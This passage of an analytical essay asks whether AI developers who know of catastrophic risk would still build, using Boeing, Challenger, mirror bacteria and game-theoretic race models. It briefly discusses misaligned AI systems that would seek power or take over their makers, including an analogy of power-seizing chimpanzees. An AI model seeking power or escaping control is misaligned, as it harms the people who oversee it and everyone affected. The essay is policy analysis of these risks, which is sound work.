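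Accidents also cost makers money. Carlsmith's example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. One crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and another in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Carlsmith, who misdates the crashes to 2017, puts the direct cost to Boeing at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* divides the direct cost into $8.6 billion in compensation to customers with grounded planes, $5 billion in unusual production costs and $6.3 billion in higher costs for the 737 MAX programme. Two years after the second crash, ABC 17 News' *The 737 Max crisis costs continues to climb* put the cancelled orders at $44 billion. Boeing might not lose all of that, but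 it also faced lower prices for the plane and perhaps $3 billion or $4 billion in extra interest.

No sensible executive would choose that outcome, but the prospect of it did not prevent either crash. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the regulator. They also listed production pressures and a culture of concealment. A penalty deters people only if they expect to incur it, and people in a hurry to produce something may not look hard for reasons to expect it.

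How much Boeing paid also depended on who was in a position to demand payment. Fortune reported that a May 2025 deal with the US Justice Department required Boeing to pay $445 million to the victims' families. That is about a twentieth of what Boeing paid its customers for grounded planes, though it had also settled with some families separately.

A large enough disaster would kill the builder too. Carlsmith notes that everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure that nobody releases it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) develops the point with the example of a machine that sprays excrement in its user's eyes. People could easily build one, but probably nobody has, because nobody wants it. She argues that if our best understanding is that a certain kind of AI would harm its makers far more than it would benefit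 them, no deep economic force pulls anyone to build it. Stopping it would not require a treaty, just as the world eats almost no sand without one, because eating sand benefits hardly anyone and people know it.

For a system like that, the motive premise is very plausible. Grace allows that people might still build one by mistake, or might be stubbornly wrong about whether it would be good for them. She also considers that building a dangerous AI might actually benefit the people who decide, because the harm would come later and those people care a great deal about a chance of scientific success.

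### Why a builder might go ahead anyway

Carlsmith says a decision to deploy a system depends on what the decision-makers believe about it and which costs and benefits they consider. Even without a rival, they may want profit, prestige, or power for themselves, their company, or their country. They may also want to cure diseases or design cleaner technology. Some are drawn by the excitement of discovery, and he cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the prospect of discovery "too sweet".

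Many of these benefits do not depend on the system being safe. A system that will eventually act against its makers can earn money and design drugs in the meantime. The makers may also expect any misbehaviour to be rare, minor or easy to contain. So they could know that a system was misaligned and still see good reasons to use it.

Fear of death may not stop someone from building dangerous AI. People have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, military victory, a political cause and scientific discovery. Carlsmith concludes that we can't rule something out merely because it would involve someone knowingly risking death, especially if that person thinks the risk is small and the prize great. Grace describes another motive, which is some people's hope that advanced AI will bring very long and healthy lives. If it arrives a little later, future generations lose almost nothing, but people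 alive today may die just before it could have saved them, so someone with this hope sees a risk of death in delaying AI as well as in rushing it.

Carlsmith's thought experiment about chimpanzees bred to be cleverer than people also suggests why a builder who knows the risk might not hold back. The chimpanzees have no wish to be helpful, and they would seize power if that would get them more of their rewards. It would be easy to turn them away if they smashed the equipment or gave useless answers. But if they could produce a vaccine during a pandemic, a government that refused it would have to let people die now to avoid a danger that might never materialise and that sounds like science fiction.

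Carlsmith thinks the temptation to go ahead may be too strong even for people who know, or strongly suspect, that such a system would seek power in circumstances that could well arise. Commercial pressure works against systems that behave badly in testing but favours those that behave well, and the more useful such a system is, the more people give up by refusing it.

The analogy assumes that the chimpanzees have dangerous aims, so it is not evidence that AI systems will. Developers shape an AI's dispositions far more closely than a breeder shapes an animal's, and they may do it well. But the motive premise is about builders who already know that something has gone wrong, and the analogy fairly describes what they would have to give up.

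### When the gamble looks worth taking

Carlsmith lists these considerations without putting numbers on them. A simple calculation shows how they combine. Suppose a builder gains *B* if all goes well and loses *L* if there is a disaster, which has probability *p*. A builder who declines neither gains nor loses anything. The average result of going ahead is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is greater than zero when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *L*), or

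*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

A builder who would gain $100 billion from success and lose $1 trillion in a disaster comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 100/1,100, or about 9%. If this builder knows that the chance is 5%, going ahead is still worth $45 billion on average. So a person can believe a system might cause a disaster and build it anyway without being deluded or dishonest. LeCun could not believe this of Amodei.

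A builder with less to lose would accept a much higher risk of disaster. Boeing lost roughly $60 billion in direct costs and cancelled orders. A loss of that size would deter a builder who hoped to gain $100 billion only if the chance of disaster was above 62%. Losses that cripple an aircraft manufacturer may therefore do little to restrain a company that hopes to earn the trillions Carlsmith imagines.

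The rule assumes that the builder cares only about the average result. Most people dislike large losses more than they like equally large gains, which would lower the limit. A company close to bankruptcy might accept a higher limit because it has little left to lose. The rule also requires a value for *p*, and nobody can measure the chance that a new kind of system will cause a catastrophe. Two builders with the same hopes and fears will make opposite decisions if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%.

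### Costs that fall on other people

A company can do far more harm than it can lose. If success would bring $100 billion, and a disaster would cost the builder $1 trillion but the world $100 trillion, the risk is worth taking for the builder up to about 9%, but for the world only up to 100/100,100, or about 0.1%. Between those two levels, going ahead is a good bet for the builder and a bad one for everyone together. At 2%, for instance, the builder gains $78 billion on average, while society loses about $1.9 trillion.

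Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Carlsmith compares AI risk to climate change, where those who burn fuel bear very little of the damage. He grants that an AI disaster could hit its makers much harder and sooner than warming hits a polluter. But each decision to deploy may add only slightly to the danger, as each tonne of carbon does, and these small risks add up.

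Builders rarely keep all the benefits of what they build, either. If an AI system cures a disease, patients gain more than the company earns. The calculation for society should include those gains, and they raise the limit:

| Benefit to society if all goes well | Highest risk worth taking for society, if a disaster costs it $100 trillion |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 9% |
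| $50 trillion | 33% |

The builder's limit stays at 9% in every row. In the third row it matches society's, because society stands to gain and lose a hundred times as much as the builder. In the last row the builder is too cautious, and would turn down a system with a 20% risk even though, on these figures, it would be worth building for society. Whether the two limits match depends on how the builder's ratio of benefit to loss compares with everyone else's.

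The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks AI companies' interests are already close to society's. He argued this in a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), an essay in favour of holding off. Extinction would kill the engineers and investors along with everybody else, so they cannot push the harm onto outsiders as a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. Higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would also reach people well beyond the company that made them possible. Barnett draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth in consumption against a one-time chance of extinction. He thinks each AI company faces much the same choice as the planner, and that they behave differently because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth.

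Barnett is right that self-interested builders will take part of the social loss into account. But a founder who succeeds gains a fortune, fame and influence on top of the benefits everyone shares, and has only one life to lose, like everyone else, so the founder's ratio of benefit to loss is higher than an ordinary person's. Barnett's argument also works best for extinction, because the builders might well survive a disaster that killed a million people. Future generations, whom Carlsmith includes among the losers, have no say in the decision.

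One remedy is to make builders pay for the harm they do to others, which brings their losses closer to society's. Carlsmith suggests that liability, regulation and market forces may explain why drug companies, which also gain by being first, have not let safety collapse. But a court cannot collect $100 trillion in damages from a company worth $1 trillion, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the case. For the worst risks, society would have to impose restraint before the system was built or deployed.

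A builder without rivals can also wait, an option the simple rule leaves out. Suppose a delay costs *c*, and safety work in the meantime reduces the chance of disaster from *p* to *q*. Waiting pays if (*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) is greater than *c*. On the original private figures, the builder should be willing to spend up to $11 billion to reduce the risk from 2% to 1%. If nobody else can take the market, a year's delay might cost less than that, so even a selfish builder would often choose to wait. This supports the motive premise better than the hope that builders will permanently give up a profitable system. On the social figures, however, the same reduction is worth about $1 trillion, so the selfish builder would stop waiting too soon.

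### Technologies that people have declined

Grace thinks it is plainly false that anything that can be built will be, although people often talk as if it were true. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work and then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

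She also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould could stop bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These cases are good evidence against inevitability and more mixed evidence for the motive premise. Nuclear power and fracking have gone ahead on a large scale, though slowly. In other cases, someone else restrained the builders. Grace mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban may have been far too cautious, but it isn't evidence of whether vaccine makers would have held back on their own.

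Human reproductive cloning, producing a baby with the same genes as an existing person, looks more like the voluntary restraint that Pinker and LeCun have in mind. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, although Grace thinks doing so would make them more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement among them to abstain. A scientist in China did use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, and went to prison for it. Nearly everyone else held back, but stigma and the threat of punishment gave them personal reasons to do so, beyond any concern for the child.

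Human cloning also offered no obvious way to make much money. A government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the clones to grow up, and they might not become scientists. An AI company can start selling access to a model within weeks of finishing it. The restraint over cloning shows that people can leave a possible technology alone, but they might not if it promised quick and enormous profits.

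### The case of mirror bacteria

A recent debate in biology is a cleaner test, because the scientists involved changed their minds at a known time. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the natural predators of bacteria might all fail against it, so if it escaped it could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

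According to *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992. Funders in the European Union, the United States and China still supported mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Most biologists had not grasped the danger. When a journalist asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first replied that they could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. No one seriously investigated whether mirror bacteria could evade immune systems until much later.

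In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists, including Church, published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal but gave it up because of their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, one of the scientists, Kate Adamala, later said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. In July 2026 Ireland reported that no research group was known to be working on one.

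Mirror bacteria are about as good an example as defenders of the motive premise could find. The money to be made from them was about the same before and after the analysis, so the scientists most likely changed their minds because they had learned of the danger. They also gave up things they cared about, including the prestige of a remarkable discovery.

But they had little income to lose. Experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years to make a mirror cell, and nobody had a product, a share price or a payroll that depended on one. Biologists can also still pursue the commercially promising part of the field, mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body and seem less likely to provoke an immune reaction, which could make them good drugs. In a brief published by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific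 advisers consider the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

AI developers might be able to draw a similar line. Sharpe's essay describes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, to build systems that combine at most two of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Such systems could still do valuable scientific work. But customers want all three. A general assistant that can carry out a long project by itself is worth more than a narrow tool that needs constant direction, so a company that stopped at Aguirre's line would give up much of what it hoped to sell.

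Many of the nearly 100 scientists and ethicists who discussed mirror life in Paris in June 2025 felt that self-regulation was not enough. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an international working group is drafting policies to prevent anyone from creating it. The World Health Organization warned in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that technologies such as mirror genomes could be key steps towards a mirror organism. The UN's advisers expect further progress to make such an organism cheaper to create and to increase the number of people who might try. The scientists who stopped did so while the work was still expensive and a mirror organism was still distant, which will not remain the case.

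Climate change, by contrast, was still getting worse more than thirty years after a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Carlsmith, who points this out, adds that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that senior officials were paying attention by the late 1960s. The profits from causing climate change were large, and most of the harm fell on others. It also involved billions of people and many governments, so it is weaker evidence of how a single organisation behaves when its own staff warn of danger.

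### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the seals and slow their movement into place. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses participants' testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

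George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people aboard.

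No competitor was in the room when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, but the Rogers Commission concluded that they did so "in order to accommodate a major customer", NASA. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. The commission thought that NASA's commitments to its own customers might occasionally have obscured engineering concerns.

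These pressures seem to have worked mainly by changing what people believed. No one testified to deciding that the schedule was worth seven lives. Lund said that he and his colleagues usually had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they tried to prove that it would fail and could not. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was tolerable, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

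The top officials responsible for the launch had not heard about the engineers' objections, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The case is therefore only partly an example of people who knew the risk and went ahead, and it gives the motive premise limited support. An organisation can still proceed with something that some of its members know is dangerous, because the knowledge does not reach the people who decide, or reaches them only after someone with a schedule to meet has softened it.

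Soares and his co-author use the Challenger disaster to argue that even a single international AI project, with no rivals, would eventually go too far. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on their book's website, notes that NASA had already delayed the launch three times, and that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their disastrous test in 1986 after three earlier attempts. Its joke that three delays are the human limit rests on two hand-picked disasters, and launches that engineers sensibly postponed are rarely written about. Their more serious point is that the project's leaders would have to keep refusing promising proposals for decades, while approving just one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

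NASA had called off the launch the day before because of high crosswinds, and nobody had to argue for that delay. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that he would also have waited for warmer weather if the written launch criteria had set the minimum at 53°F instead of 31°F. People seem to hold back more readily when they have agreed on a limit beforehand than when they have to settle the question the night before. But people who want to proceed may set the limit aside. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the damaged seals, and the manager of the booster project had waived it for six flights in a row.

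## How rivals change the decision

A builder that stands to gain $100 billion from success and lose $1 trillion in a disaster should be willing to pay up to $11 billion for a delay that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. But if the delay also gives a rival an extra 20% chance of taking the $100 billion market, its expected cost is about $20 billion, which is more than the delay is worth. The delay may also reduce the risk by less than one percentage point, because the rival might release an equally dangerous system in the meantime. So a builder that knows the risk and would wait if it had no rivals may still go ahead.

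### The argument that someone else will build it

Many people who fear AI and build it anyway say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. Others make the same argument about countries. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian ones, and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, collect such statements, set out the assumptions behind them and argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. In a form that covers both companies and countries, the argument runs like this:

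1. It will soon be possible to build the system.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. It matters a great deal who that is.
4. Someone less careful, or with worse intentions, is already trying to build it or soon will be.
5. Therefore it is better for us to build it first than to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that such systems may come soon, but they doubt that being first brings a decisive advantage. If AI improves in small steps, a country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep. AI companies cannot yet stop the best-equipped state hackers from stealing a model. A country that feared subjugation might also sabotage its rival's data centres or fire missiles at them. AI that rapidly improved itself could open up a large lead, but people would also be more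 likely to lose control of it, and the leading country would then not have won.

Who wins the race may also matter less than it seems, because some dangers threaten any winner. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, the paper lists deliberate misuse, a preventive war started by the side losing the race, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Even a system that did exactly what its owners intended would remove only the danger of a misaligned takeover.

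Racing also leaves less time to deal with these dangers. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Defenders of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that those systems may help with the research. That may be true of technical work, but treaties, laws and public debate don't speed up when AI does. And a test that reveals a danger is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind its rivals.

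The most important objection to declining is that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway. No rival is certain to race, but a country that starts racing gives the others a reason to follow, so acting on this prediction can make it true. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and companies published many frontier models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

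This answers the argument about countries better than the argument about companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly do compete. But each company can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and they cannot all be right.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as a game between two sides, in which a higher number means a better outcome for the player.

| What happens | Value to a player, according to defenders of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
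|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this player races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

On the view that favours racing, a player does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. On the critics' figures, a player should hold back if its rival holds back and race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, in which a player's choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. If the sizes of the numbers mattered, a player should hold back whenever it thought the chance of its rival doing so was above one in three. But only the order of the numbers is meant to count, and a player that dreaded being left behind, and valued it at −5 instead of 0, would need to be 75% confident that its rival would hold back.

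They reach their final figures in steps. After they count the dangers of racing and the doubts about winning, holding back still only matches racing if the rival holds back, and does worse if the rival races. Holding back becomes the best reply to a restrained rival only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because of what countries could achieve by cooperating. Their case therefore depends on cooperation being possible and valuable, as well as on racing being dangerous. They take no position on what to do about a rival who will race whatever happens, which is usually what people mean when they say that someone else will build it.

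### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Rivalry can make a builder reckless even if a disaster would be as bad for the builder as for everybody else. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) shows this with a simple model. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

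A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and would then succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower stays behind as long as

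*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. Its safety is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead, Δ, is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%, although neither team has become less competent or more willing to take risks.

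*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model affects every team equally. Sharing the loss does not make the teams careful, since the leader cuts safety to keep the follower from winning, and the follower would accept more risk to avoid losing. This is a reason to doubt Barnett's suggestion that AI companies' interests are close to society's because extinction would kill their staff too.

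In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond to its rivals, for example by slowing down after one of them does.

### When self-interest produces restraint

Real companies can watch one another and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms that can do this would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote in September, shortly after the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development.

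In the model, each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Racing means always developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

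A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a lower rate β for each unit of its rival's. The firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace together, they both advance at speed *g*, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any risk. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the future is then worth

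1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If they race together, their profits grow faster, at α − β. But the hazard works like an extra discount rate, because a disaster would wipe out everything that came after it:

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing together is worth more than racing together when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Comparing the value of racing together with the value of pacing together doesn't determine what each firm will do, because neither firm can choose either outcome alone. To predict their choices, we need to find the equilibria, which are the pairs of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. If racing together is worth more than pacing together, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm could start racing and do at least as well as if both had raced. If pacing together is worth more, it can be an equilibrium, because if one firm started racing,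 its rival would soon race too.

However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when both firms would prefer to pace. Consider a firm slightly ahead of its rival, at the threshold, and suppose that the rival will race regardless. By slowing from 1 to *g*, the leader avoids the hazard λ until the rival catches up, but it loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. Because the rival does not slow down in return, β no longer reduces the cost. Slowing down pays only if

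λ > (1 − *g*)α.

Take invented yearly figures of α = 1, β = 0.8, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3. The firms prefer joint pacing if the hazard is above 0.1, but joint racing remains an equilibrium unless the hazard is above 0.5.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together, in years of current profit | Value of pacing together | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | racing, but not permanent pacing |
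| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | either racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 5 | pacing, but not permanent racing |

A hazard of 0.3 means about a 26% chance of disaster in the first year. Both firms would be twice as well off if they both paced, yet they may race because each expects the other to race. At a hazard of 0.6, the leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium.

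This is the best formal support for the idea that builders who see a danger will hold back. Neither firm cares about anyone else and no regulator constrains them, but a large enough shared danger gives both a reason to stop racing. Faster safety research also helps. If *g* were 0.8, the two cut-offs would fall from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.04 and 0.2.

But it gives little reassurance when the hazard is low. At 0.05 a year both firms gain by racing, and Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms discount the future heavily enough, racing for ever is the only possible outcome. At that hazard, ten years above the threshold would bring a 39% chance of disaster. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. They might also cooperate in ways that are profitable but unsafe. At middling hazards, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

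If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger remained.

In the bleaker model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the advantage of being first leads players to race however large the catastrophe would be. A shared loss can stop affecting a player's decision if the player expects its rival to deploy regardless, because it then faces the loss whatever it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so the size of the danger affects its choice. Which model fits AI better depends largely on how much the leading company can reduce the danger by slowing down.

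### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but AI companies often use a model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a system and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of 1 − *g* for each year of lag, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

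Pacing survives any lag if the hazard is high enough, but only a short lag if the hazard is moderate. If the hazard is too low for pacing, openness does not help. With the invented figures above, pacing survives a lag of up to two and a half years when the hazard is 0.3, but only about seven months when it is 0.15. For comparison, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about four months before it made them generally available. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR's have, could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment.

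Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. With two teams, complete enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 50% if the teams know nothing and 67% if they know both teams' capabilities. Each team in this model plays only once, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives it a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to what they see, the same information lets each hold back on condition that the other does. AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so openness should usually help them hold back, though a company that finds it is falling behind may still speed up.

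### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a numerical model of a race among three companies. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three hoped to gain.

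| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down and the others respond | 0.06% at one, 35% at the others | about 20 months for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The companies race because each gains more from speed than the group does. Acting together, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points, the assumed loss from waiting a month. A company acting alone counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 points. It also worries that the delay will help a rival win the market, which adds another 7.5 points. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative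 hazard by at least about 8.3 points, 33 times what the group would require.

One company's restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve, but it would still be well worth having. Most of the fall follows from the assumption that each company creates a third of the danger. Even if the rivals did not slow down at all, the chance would fall to about 61%. A company that believed these figures could not call its own restraint pointless, although it would be giving up its best chance of leading the market.

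Gan presents this as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the commercial prize is half of what the industry stands to gain, and that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability. The strength of competition was then set to whatever value would make companies choose that half. The model therefore explains how a race at that speed could happen, but doesn't predict that one will.

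If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, but these are for the overall risk, which should be lower than the risk in an all-out race.

Spending more on safety helps less if the companies keep racing. When all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if they did not respond by racing faster. With the same spending and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the companies little because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

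One of Gan's results favours LeCun's case for open research. If every company immediately published its capability discoveries, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

The companies in Gan's model race at a level of risk that might persuade the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to hold back. One reason is that each company in Gan's model chooses a single level of spending and keeps to it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. Gan accepts that companies might behave differently if they could observe and respond to one another.

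### An experiment with a simple race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. Of the 471 people recruited online, the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, or half that in a tie.

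A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier model that explains why the maximum should matter. It covers short races for a very large prize among developers who copy whoever does best. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and fails with probability *p*, two unsafe developers gain 1.5(1 − *p*) for every 1 that two safe developers would gain. Safety is therefore better for both when *p* is above one third. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, so unsafe development still spreads when *p* is below about 78%. On this theory, players facing a 60% risk should face a dilemma, and players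 facing a 90% risk should mostly choose safety.

Both of the researchers' preregistered main hypotheses failed. People whose maximum risk was 90% chose unsafe development as often as people whose maximum was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed modestly from the other two.

The rules may partly explain why the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% mattered so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. If the player instead chooses unsafe development once, they win the race and face a ninth of the maximum risk. They then earn an average of about 99 units if the maximum is 90%, and about 103 if it is 60%.

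When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the rival's previous choice mattered most. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. But this effect fell just short of statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

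These findings came from searching the data after the main hypotheses had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Even so, if people do copy a rival's risks, as the players seemed to, one company that cuts corners may make others more willing to do the same, though copying could also help spread restraint.

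### Why drug companies compete without abandoning safety

Drug companies compete, yet medicines are much safer than they would be if competition were enough to ruin safety. Carlsmith thinks market forces, regulation and liability may explain this, but regards it as an open, empirical question whether AI will go the same way.

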